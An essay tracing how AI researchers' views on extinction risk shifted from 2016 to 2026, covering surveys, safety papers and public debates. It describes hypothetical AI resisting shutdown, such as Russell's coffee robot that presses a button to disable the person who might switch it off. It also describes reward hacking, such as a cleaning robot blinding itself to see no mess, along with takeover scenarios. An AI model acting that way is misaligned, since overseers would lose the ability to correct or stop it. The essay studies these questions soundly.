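Opinion on an intelligence explosion was more evenly spread. The questionnaire described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and speeds up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. Twenty-nine per cent thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds and 50% thought it unlikely. Many researchers seem to have understood the idea of a "hard takeoff" well enough to have an opinion on it, though Alexander had accused most of them of not understanding it.

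### How much weight the answers can bear

Grace and colleagues looked up the public profiles of 399 people who did not answer the 2016 survey. These non-respondents had on average 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with about 2,740 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. The paper describes the differences as small, but chance is unlikely to explain them. The best-known public sceptics were also senior and heavily cited, so the survey may have under-represented researchers like them.

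Neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, so the absence of famous researchers may not have distorted the dates much. But the paper does not report the same test for the questions about danger. Years later Grace, in *FAQ*, a defence of the AI Impacts surveys, called their method substantially stronger than is typical for polls of AI researchers and cited a larger survey with a response rate of only 4%. That is a good reason to prefer her survey to its rivals, but it doesn't show what the four fifths who didn't respond in 2016 thought.

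Wording also had a large effect on the answers to two logically equivalent questions. Respondents who were asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 40 years away. Others, who were asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, gave a median answer of 30%.

The difference was even larger when respondents first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then said when machines could do every occupation. The median respondent gave this an even chance of happening within 90 years, fifty years later than for HLMI. But machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so the automation of all jobs cannot come after HLMI. In the versions that asked for probabilities, respondents put the chance within twenty years at 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for all occupations.

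Alexander concluded that it was hard to argue that AI experts had a strong opinion on the date. The same doubt applies to the 5%. Grace's team asked only one question about good and bad outcomes, so nobody knows how much different wording would have changed the answer. Someone with five boxes to fill may type 5 in the last one to mean "small but not impossible", without meaning that the chance is one in twenty rather than one in a thousand. AI Impacts thought it especially notable that scientists would give their own project a 5% chance of an outcome near extinction, but admitted that the figure might be a "misuse of small probabilities".

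A third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and 39% said they had thought about it a lot or a great deal. The paper gives no comparable figures for how much they had thought about the danger.

### What researchers believed about one another

In the 2016 survey, a majority said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, though AI Impacts gives no exact share. They were badly mistaken about their field. Some respondents gave HLMI a probability close to 100% by 2035, while others gave it 20% or less by 2100.

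Forecasts varied widely with where respondents had been undergraduates. In aggregate, those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Both groups published at the same conferences and could read the same papers, so something besides the published evidence probably affected their forecasts.

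Researchers might not have noticed this disagreement, for innocent reasons. Someone who thought HLMI could come at any time between 2030 and 2150 may have felt little disagreement with anyone. Researchers may also have seldom discussed dates with colleagues and assumed that the colleagues shared their opinion. In either case, a researcher who said "nobody in the field expects this soon" could have been sincere but mistaken.

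The survey also asked how far public concern about AI came from misunderstandings of the research, and what the most important misunderstandings were. Of the 118 people who answered, 74 described one or more. The most common complaint was that the public thought the technology was more advanced than it was. Thirteen people said the public underestimated how far off AGI was at the current rate of progress, nine said the same about general, open-ended abilities, and ten said the public overrated existing systems in some other way. Two said the opposite, that the public thought strong AI was further away than it was. Eleven objected to the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them. Seven blamed fiction for the misunderstandings, and five blamed poor reporting.

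These anonymous complaints resemble what LeCun and Ng were telling reporters, so the famous sceptics seem to have spoken for many quieter colleagues on this subject. But the question invited such complaints by asking for misunderstandings, and respondents who thought the public was right to worry had little to write. Some of the complaints also don't address Russell's argument. Five people said that the public wrongly expects AI to go outside its programming, whereas Russell feared harm from a machine that followed its programming exactly.

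Russell had his own evidence that senior colleagues who had shown no concern in public were worried in private. In the remark that *AI Researchers On AI Risk* reprints, he gave their view as "the sooner we take it seriously the better", but he did not say how many of them there were. He was also the person a worried professor was most likely to confide in, while an unworried one had no reason to seek him out. He may well have described his own conversations accurately without knowing how typical they were.

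The surveys are consistent with his report but do not confirm it. Many respondents who were not campaigning about AI risk gave bad outcomes a non-negligible probability, but none of the surveys included a question about what respondents had said in public. A researcher who answered 5% in 2016 might never have spoken about the subject, or might have said much the same openly to anyone who asked.

Press coverage also created some of the gap between public and private opinion. Galef (2015), in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, describes an April 2015 radio broadcast in which all three guests stressed how much they agreed. Newspapers had portrayed Eric Horvitz as disagreeing with Bill Gates, but Horvitz said on air that the reported disagreements were overblown. Listeners heard a senior researcher give a moderate opinion without anonymity.

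### Granting the argument and working on something else

If the same people answered the whole set of questions about Russell's argument, at least a third must have said both that the problem was at least moderately important and that work on it was less valuable than other work in AI. Alexander found this disturbing. He compared it to the way people agree that the poor need necessities more than they themselves need luxuries, but keep buying luxuries because giving the money away would be a lot of work and make them look weird. He wondered whether some researchers likewise accepted the argument but thought "Nobody does that!" when it came to worrying about it.

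He tried to estimate the size of the inconsistency. About half the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years, and 70% accepted that Russell had a point. He estimated that 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not. He multiplied the three shares and got 14% who believed that AI might arrive soon, become superintelligent and be hostile. Yet only 5% called the problem one of the most important in the field, and 1.4% called work on it much more valuable than other work.

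Alexander's calculation assumes that the three opinions are unrelated, as he acknowledged. It also counts giving something a 10% chance as believing it. A researcher could be among his 14% and still think that HLMI would probably take fifty years and that somebody would solve Russell's problem before then. That researcher could consistently choose to work on something else.

Many of the 63% could defend their answer in the same way. They might have thought, like Ng, that nobody yet knew enough about AGI to make useful progress, or that better machine learning had to come first. This defense is harder to maintain for anyone who literally believed in a 5% chance of extinction, because even a slim chance of doing useful work early would then be worth more than most conference papers. Either these researchers thought early work was close to useless, or they did not mean the 5% literally, or they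 had never considered the two answers together, and no question in the questionnaire distinguished between these explanations.

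## 2016 to 2019: safety research is accepted, talk of extinction is not

In June 2016, while AI Impacts was still collecting answers to its survey, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of research problems about "accidents". The paper defined these as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by choosing the wrong objective, training a system carelessly or making some other mistake in building it.

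### A robot that cleans an office

Most of the examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concern a fictional cleaning robot. In reward hacking, a robot rewarded for an office free of mess might switch off its own vision so that it finds none. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting it to throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones when it can't ask people about every object. Safe exploration means letting it experiment with mopping without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means a robot trained on factory floors should not use the same harsh chemicals in an office. The remaining problem, avoiding negative side effects, is the closest to Stuart Russell's argument.

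Suppose the robot earns its reward by moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will knock it over if that saves even a little time. The designers can subtract points for a broken vase, but they can't list everything breakable in an office. They might instead penalise every change to the room. The simplest way is to subtract from the reward the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state and its initial state. But then the robot would also try to stop people from changing anything, since their changes would reduce its reward.

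A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings. Under one standard measure of influence, a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses would count as trivial, because the robot can only press it or not. A robot penalised for influence might also smash the vase straight away to remove the option of smashing it later.

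This is Russell's point about the variables that an objective leaves out, but the harm is a broken vase rather than a ruined planet. A doctoral student could test a solution in a simulated room and publish the result. Amodei and colleagues left out the larger stakes on purpose. They cited Nick Bostrom's book as an example of "extreme scenarios", which they wrote were not needed to discuss accidents productively and could lead to speculation without precision. They listed FHI and MIRI under "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. Whether a machine would let people switch it off is central to Russell's case, but they mentioned it in a parenthesis, as an interesting problem in its own right. They did say that the risk of larger accidents was hard to gauge, and that research should stay relevant as systems became more powerful.

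Later papers used the list in different ways. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applied all five problems to programs that improve designs by a process like natural selection. Side effects had seldom arisen in this kind of work because researchers usually built simulated worlds where a robot could not damage anything important. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the list a "landmark paper" and placed it in a field that focuses on the long-term risks of AGI. Side effects became a research topic with its own test environments and papers, such as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020).

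David Krueger remembers 2016 as the year of the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference. One workshop at ICML that summer was called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a title that didn't mention safety or extinction.

These papers and workshops show that some researchers could now publish on part of the problem, but they do not show that colleagues respected the work. In the summer of 2017 Matthew Rahtz, who was studying in Zürich, wrote an essay called *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?* for the newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group. He was less worried about the shortage of risk research than about its reputation as "something of a silly thing to work on" (Rahtz, 2017). He feared that this reputation would put off newcomers, and that the rest of the field might become too hostile to use the results. He blamed press coverage of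 Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, which had made some researchers defensive. One was Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, who had signed the FLI open letter in January 2015. Later that year he called talk of a superintelligent machine making its own decisions "absurd", because engineers knew how hard it was to get any input into these systems.

Rahtz relied on a few quotations and his own impressions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* thanks him for his comments on a draft, so the silliness didn't put him off.

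### What the official reports concluded

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Eric Horvitz had helped to start at Stanford, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016, the month Oren Etzioni wrote up his survey. Etzioni and Rodney Brooks were both on its panel of seventeen. The report found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", on the grounds that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future.

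The panel left out military uses and considered only life in a typical North American city up to 2030, so someone who feared superintelligence in 2060 could still accept the finding. The remark about superhuman robots that annoyed Russell went further and suggested that they were probably impossible. The panel also thought that fear itself could be harmful. If society approached AI mainly with suspicion, it said, the resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making it safe.

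The White House published its own report in October. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints the main conclusion, that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". The White House committee argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not these concerns were justified. It said the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. The committee thought it prudent to pay some attention to harmful superintelligence, but not to make it the main driver of policy.

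This is a good argument if the long-term danger is a larger version of today's accidents, as Amodei and colleagues hoped, but not if the danger calls for measures that nobody would take to address today's problems, such as a limit on how capable a system anyone may build. The committee also relied on a "current consensus" among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, although a footnote gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries later.

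MIRI called the White House report very promising because a government had acknowledged the subject and recommended research. Bill Hibbard, who had written a book about superintelligent machines in 2002, disagreed. He complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that this underestimate had led to weak recommendations on transparency. Newspaper readers got a simpler message from the headline of Mlot (2016), "White House: We're researching AI, but don't worry about killer robots".

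The White House had also asked for public comments. In the AAAI's letter, Stephen Smith wrote that research to make AI safer was urgently needed and that the government should fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". But he also wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and that false perceptions of threat should not hold back research. He considered loss of control of an AI system no different from loss of control of any other autonomous system. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group said that superintelligence was decades away and might never come, and complained about "celebrity non-experts".

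X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, endorsed the five problems in *Concrete Problems* as the right technical challenges. Even Bostrom's letter used the paper's names for two of its four proposed "shovel ready" research topics, scalable oversight and reward hacking. MIRI chose these extracts and warned that it had cut some important nuance, but the AAAI's statement is clear enough to show that its members could ask for money to keep AI under control as long as they did not give Bostrom's reasons.

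### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of technology, raised a different objection in a June 2016 *New York Times* article, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She argued that anxiety about superintelligence distracted people from AI systems that were already discriminating against women and minorities. Her objection doesn't depend on any forecast about AGI. The public, journalists and funders have limited attention, and on this view their focus on a speculative harm was leaving real victims without help.

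In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who says his sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, examines what the objection assumes. He imagines two neighbouring fields that share a pool of attention and money. If the pool is fixed, whatever one field gains the other loses. But publicity for one field may persuade people that the consequences of AI matter in general, enlarging the pool enough for both to gain.

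He cites two early studies of which effect is larger. One tracked attention to AI ethics, using several measures, after the open letters about extinction in spring 2023, and found that it rose substantially over the rest of the year. The letters may not have been the cause, because so much else happened in AI that year. In the other study, an experiment, people became more supportive of work on present harms after reading about AI safety. We can't infer from either study what happened in 2016, when far fewer people were interested in either subject, but both are a reason to doubt that Crawford's objection holds in general.

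Häggström concedes that the distraction argument is much stronger if the danger of extinction isn't real, because then any money spent on that danger is wasted. Anyone who uses it against Russell therefore also has to answer Russell's own argument.

At the technical level the two concerns overlapped. The AI100 panel mentioned speech recognition that worked badly for women and people with accents as an example of how AI might treat people unfairly. Amodei and colleagues proposed a safety experiment on almost the same problem, which was to train a speech system on standard recordings and test whether it could tell when it was failing on accented speech. They also wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness and privacy.

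### Asilomar, Zuckerberg and Brooks

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years before. The conference produced 23 principles for AI, one of which called for efforts to mitigate catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Prominent researchers thus signed a document that used the word "existential". But a researcher who thought the expected impact was close to zero could also sign it and still believe that almost no effort was needed.

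In the same month the JASON group, scientists who advise the US Department of Defense, reported that claims of existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed", because nothing in the current AI revolution pointed to a similar revolution in AGI. Rahtz quoted this and replied that those who were worried had never said AGI was imminent. They thought the danger was serious enough to prepare for even if it was very far away.

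In July 2017 the public argument became a quarrel between two businessmen, neither of them an AI researcher. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible", and Elon Musk answered that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". *We're told to fear robots*, a book extract in Popular Science, claimed that most AI experts weren't losing sleep over a robot uprising. That may have been true, but experts could be unworried and still put the chance of disaster at 5%, which was the median answer in the 2016 survey.

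Brooks made a more careful case that autumn in an essay on mistakes in predicting the future of AI. He said that we can rightly assume a person who describes a photograph can do many related things, but that we can't assume the same of a program. He also argued that an imagined technology with no stated limits is like magic, since no evidence could count against claims about it. Both are good reasons to distrust confident predictions of superintelligence. In reply to Hollywood's version of the danger, he said that malevolent superintelligent machines would not appear suddenly in a world otherwise like ours. People would first live with less capable and less hostile machines, and would adapt. That would be reassuring if the earlier machines failed in the same ways as the later ones, and if people could still correct the later ones.

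### The coffee robot

Yann LeCun complained that at one time every article about AI had come with a picture of the Terminator, according to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*. He also used the Terminator in the title of an article he published with Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, on 26 September 2019.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution as primates. They pointed to orangutans, which are clever but live mostly alone, and to female Asian elephants, which cooperate without a clear hierarchy. They said that intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't supply them, and that AI systems have no survival instinct like the one natural selection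 gave animals. They also repeated the objection that fear of an AI takeover distracts from other risks, and said that weapons and lost jobs were more worrying than an inadvertent takeover.

LeCun had been making the argument about instincts for years. This time, Russell and Yoshua Bengio joined the discussion under his Facebook post of the article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. A commenter named Elliot Olds began by saying that he had never seen LeCun directly address the main worry, which is that an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't make money while it is off.

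Russell reduced this to a tiny Markov decision process, a mathematical model that specifies the situations a machine can be in, what it can do in each, what is likely to follow and what earns a reward. The machine's only reward is 1 for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off first, with some small probability *p*, but the machine can press a button that disables the person. If it leaves the button alone, it earns 1 − *p* on average, and if it presses the button, it earns 1. So it presses the button however small *p* is, although nobody has given it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

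The model is a reply to the claim that somebody would have to build in a drive to dominate. But its result depends partly on the assumption that the machine loses nothing by pressing the button, which Zador attacked. He said that killing people is risky because they retaliate and might build robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button has an expected loss *c*, the machine presses it only when *c* is smaller than *p*. Zador was right that this could restrain a machine, though only while people remained strong enough to make *c* large. He added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he wanted to avoid that too.

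Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell. LeCun said that once the robot had delivered the coffee, it would have no further reason to protect itself. He said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding new ones. He argued that even a brilliant machine could be physically attacked, just as a virus can kill a person. He also claimed that a second machine designed only to stop the first would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He complained that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair* for not understanding the argument. He said he understood it but thought it was relevant only in a fantasy world.

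LeCun's first reply works for a single cup of coffee but not for Olds's stock trader, whose job never ends. The guardian machine would also need an objective. Bengio, summing up what he took to be Russell's worry, pointed out that this machine might be armed and have the wrong objective. LeCun also argued that a goal adopted as a means to something else drives behavior much less strongly than a built-in one, and asked how else one could explain orangutans. Orangutans show that an intelligent animal need not seek dominance, but they do not show that the machines people build will be like them.

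The discussion then moved from whether designers would make a bad mistake to whether they could correct it. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that did not share our values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell wrote, giving social media systems that maximise clicks as one example. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Both men thought this proved their case, Russell because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun said the company had noticed the side effects and dealt with them, as engineers had with early jets that lost their wings.

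I think that on Facebook they were both right.

But Facebook's software could not stop engineers from updating it, and Russell was worried about a machine that could. LeCun said that controlling machines would be much easier than controlling people because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, but this assumes that the machine does not stop them.

LeCun answered that no such machine existed. He argued that engineers trained the systems of 2019 in advance, and that the systems then did their task without regard for the objective, so they could not find new strategies to pursue it. Until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous intelligent machine, he said, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) opened with that line. Russell replied that people can see the trouble with giving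 a future system a fixed objective without knowing how the system will work. He wanted machines that are uncertain about what people value and therefore avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear.

Russell's model shows what a perfect optimiser would do in a situation he had specified, but not how likely engineers are to build anything like it. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective and that there would be mistakes. His case therefore depends on people surviving the first serious mistake and still being able to fix it. He believed they would, because existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody had designed fossil fuel companies to endanger humanity.

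Bengio suggested that the real disagreement might be over how much risk to accept. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and Russell was not. If failure meant extinction, the remaining 0.1% would equal nearly eight million deaths on average, so the difference is larger than it sounds. Bengio himself was more worried that a foolish or greedy person would release a dangerous AI. But although he had told his lab five years earlier that people read too much science fiction, he now found it hard to rule out systems that could foil people's attempts to give them safe objectives. He also thought it was not too early to start work on the problem.

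### Dinner with GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text it was given, but at first released only a small version. It said that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. Many researchers thought this caution was excessive, even though OpenAI was worried about misuse by people rather than extinction.

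Nicholas Carlini, who studied attacks on machine learning systems at Google, was one of them. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) recalls a dinner that OpenAI held in San Francisco for academic and industry researchers to discuss what GPT-2 might lead to. He went as Google's representative because he thought the model posed no serious risk and wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He still thinks he was basically right about GPT-2, which he says did "exactly zero damage to anyone".

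He now says that he was right for the wrong reasons, which he considers worse than being wrong for the right ones. GPT-2 was harmless only because it wasn't capable enough to do harm. Others had argued that later tools of the same kind could be dangerous, and he thinks they were right to worry. His earlier position was still reasonable, because somebody has to judge the system that exists now, and a company that held back every model with a potentially dangerous successor would never release anything. His mistake was to treat GPT-2's weakness as a reason not to worry about its successors.

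Carlini wrote this in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, an AI company that Dario Amodei of *Concrete Problems* co-founded. He still thinks extinction is less likely than harms such as mass surveillance and automated fraud. He has found that many reasonable researchers dismiss these nearer dangers too, because the extinction argument sounds like science fiction. He advises people who fear extinction to talk to the public about serious risks it is willing to hear about, much as Amodei and colleagues had done with their cleaning robot.

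## 2020 to 2026: who changed their minds and who did not

In 2020 OpenAI followed GPT-2 with GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many adjustable connections. Both were large language models, neural networks that learn from an enormous collection of writing to predict the next word of a text. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple sums without separate training for any of these tasks. Its design was close to GPT-2's, so most of the improvement came from size. Five years earlier Andrew Ng had concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas, and people who agreed with him now had to ask how far the existing ideas would go.

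### What language researchers thought in mid-2022

The researchers closest to these models worked in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked them to agree or disagree with about thirty contentious statements for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). There was no neutral option, but respondents could say that a question was badly posed or that they knew too little to answer. After each group of statements, they also guessed what share of the field would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%.

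The conference version, by Michael and colleagues, gives both figures for every statement. The most relevant ones are these, with the statements shortened:

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
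| Decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |

Months before ChatGPT existed, more than a third of those who took a side thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. They didn't necessarily agree with Stuart Russell, since someone might call a 1% chance plausible, an all-out nuclear war might leave survivors, and the statement didn't specify how AI would cause the disaster. Women (46%) and members of under-represented minorities (53%) agreed with the statement more often than others. Michael and colleagues suggest that present-day harm to these groups may have made them pessimistic about how people will manage dangerous technology.

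Some respondents said that nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and that they would have agreed with something milder. Others objected that AI doesn't make decisions, because people choose its data and design and decide where to use it. About 87% of respondents expected NLP research to do more good than harm in future, and about a third of them still thought a catastrophe plausible.

Respondents' guesses about their colleagues' views on catastrophe were almost exactly right on average. That counts against the idea that language researchers in 2022 were hiding a common fear from one another, but an average can be right even when individual guesses are wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Respondents did misjudge their colleagues on other questions. They thought almost half the field believed that scale would solve everything, when only a sixth did, and they underestimated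 how many expected a social revolution.

The 327 people in these results were only about 5% of the active authors the survey was meant to cover. More than a third had heard about it on Twitter, and 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional society. One of the organisers, Sam Bowman, worked on AI safety, so his contacts may have been unusually interested in AGI. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary that a team member posted for readers interested in AI risk, had "major catastrophe plausible" in its title, though nearly two thirds of those who took a side disagreed.

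### Hinton and Bengio

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the paper he had thought machines more intelligent than people were thirty to fifty years away, or even longer, but no longer thought so. He soon guessed five to twenty years, without much confidence.

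Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-4 had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet stored far more knowledge than any one person has. He took this as a sign that its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. Identical copies of a network can also learn from different data and pool the changes to their connections, whereas people have to share their knowledge slowly, in words.

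Ng had drawn the opposite conclusion from machine translation in 2015, when he argued that people must have the better algorithm because they learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text a machine needs. Ng was considering how much text a machine needs, while Hinton was considering how many connections it uses to store what it has learned. Both observations can be correct, because a network may store a great deal in few connections and still need far more text than a child. Hinton's argument is a reason to doubt that brains are superior in every respect, but it doesn't establish a date.

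Hinton's later memory of when he had expected AI to arrive fits well with what he said at the time. In 2015 a *New Yorker* reporter heard him say that he did not expect it before 2070, which was 55 years away. He also said that year that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. His opinion about control therefore hardly changed in 2023, when newspapers presented him as a convert. He had changed his estimate of when AI would arrive. He had also stopped defending his research with a remark he used to borrow from Robert Oppenheimer, that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it.

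Yoshua Bengio also names ChatGPT as the turning point. Machines had mastered language sooner than he expected, and he cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between a few years and a couple of decades. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

In his essay that year on the psychology of AI researchers, Bengio wrote that the argument for existential risk was hard to accept because it was painful to doubt his own work and because the argument threatened researchers' view of themselves as people who do good. He thought people in that position, himself included, would tend to dismiss it or take comfort in any argument that absolved them.

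Bengio's account of a turning point in 2023 leaves out some earlier steps. David Krueger remembers him accepting by about 2016 that a few people should work on the problem. In 2019, Bengio commented on Yann LeCun's Facebook post that it was not too early to start. His psychological explanation also assumes that he used to be wrong. If the danger turns out to be small, he showed good judgement when he "looked the other way" in 2015. The explanation is also hard to test, because it can be used against any sceptic, whatever their reasons.

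On 30 May 2023 both men signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit run by Dan Hendrycks. The one-sentence statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too. So did Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who in 2009 had reported their panel's "overall skepticism" about loss of control, and Scott Aaronson, who had once thought paper clip machines were a distraction from climate change.

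The 2015 open letter called for "robust and beneficial" AI, and readers could supply their own reasons for wanting it. Anyone who signed the 2023 statement had to endorse the word "extinction". But the statement gave no probability or date, so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

### LeCun, Ng and Huang

LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He did not sign the statement. In 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." When a safety researcher resigned from OpenAI that year and called for urgent work on controlling machines smarter than people, LeCun replied that researchers would first need even the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

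He had set the same condition in 2019, and he did not think GPT-4 met it. He thinks language models don't understand the physical world, have no lasting memory and can't plan, and that making them bigger won't change this. In 2022 he published an outline of a machine that would have these abilities. It would predict the results of its actions and choose the actions that best met its objectives, and engineers would build in further objectives as guardrails. He left Meta, formerly Facebook, at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on such systems.

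So LeCun is trying to build something close to the machine Russell warned about, with constraints added. The disagreement over the coffee robot was already about whether engineers can write adequate constraints and correct them in time, and the arrival of chatbots did little to settle it.

In June 2023, Ng said he could not see how AI would cause extinction and asked people who thought it could to explain how. Hinton was one of them, and in a recorded conversation he and Ng agreed that language models understand something of the world and that researchers should reach a common view of the risks, as climate scientists had done.

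That December, Ng wrote in his newsletter that he had tried to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He gave it a pretend function for starting a thermonuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that people cause most of them. In many attempts with different wording, GPT-4 never called the function and instead chose measures such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

Ng's experiment is a better argument than his comparison to overpopulation on Mars, because it tests something. In the simplest version of the paper clip story, the machine takes its instruction literally and ignores everything its owner left unsaid. GPT-4 evidently filled in some of what Ng had left unsaid, because it had learned from human writing and OpenAI had then trained it to behave acceptably. The experiment is weaker evidence about later systems that work on a task for hours and get their reward from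 an automatic score. Long before the experiment, Russell had also granted that a capable machine might know what people want and still not act on it.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. In a podcast interview in January 2026, he complained that well-respected people had done a lot of damage by telling a "doomer" story out of science fiction. He argued that the story frightened people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He also said that companies asking governments for more regulation had a conflict of interest.

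### Is extinction talk an industry strategy?

Huang's last point has become one of the most common objections. Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. LeCun made the same accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model for hacking. Kohout (2026), who has built and researched AI, goes beyond commercial motives in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* and traces the warnings to ideologies common in the technology industry.

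The theory has some merit. A licence that costs millions hurts a start-up more than it hurts OpenAI, and a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. But the theory explains some people much better than others. Hinton gave up a job at Google, Bengio is an academic, and most of the researchers who answer surveys do not stand to gain from licensing. The sceptics have interests too. Huang sells chips to all the competing AI companies, and LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims equally carefully.

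The strategy theory had a harder test in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first and largest stage of training language models. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making its systems share human values, backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. The newspaper asked people including Krueger, who now runs a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to society, to explain the danger.

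According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. He said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible", and that he heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the reputational pressure of the 2010s had weakened but not disappeared. However, he is only one witness, and he didn't say how many people he meant. The number of Russell's worried colleagues in 2015 was similarly unspecified.

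Others soon gave higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several, including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming nobody regulates AI or agrees to slow down. The figures can't be averaged because each has its own time limit and conditions. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, one of the six people who wrote about the office-cleaning robot in 2016, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

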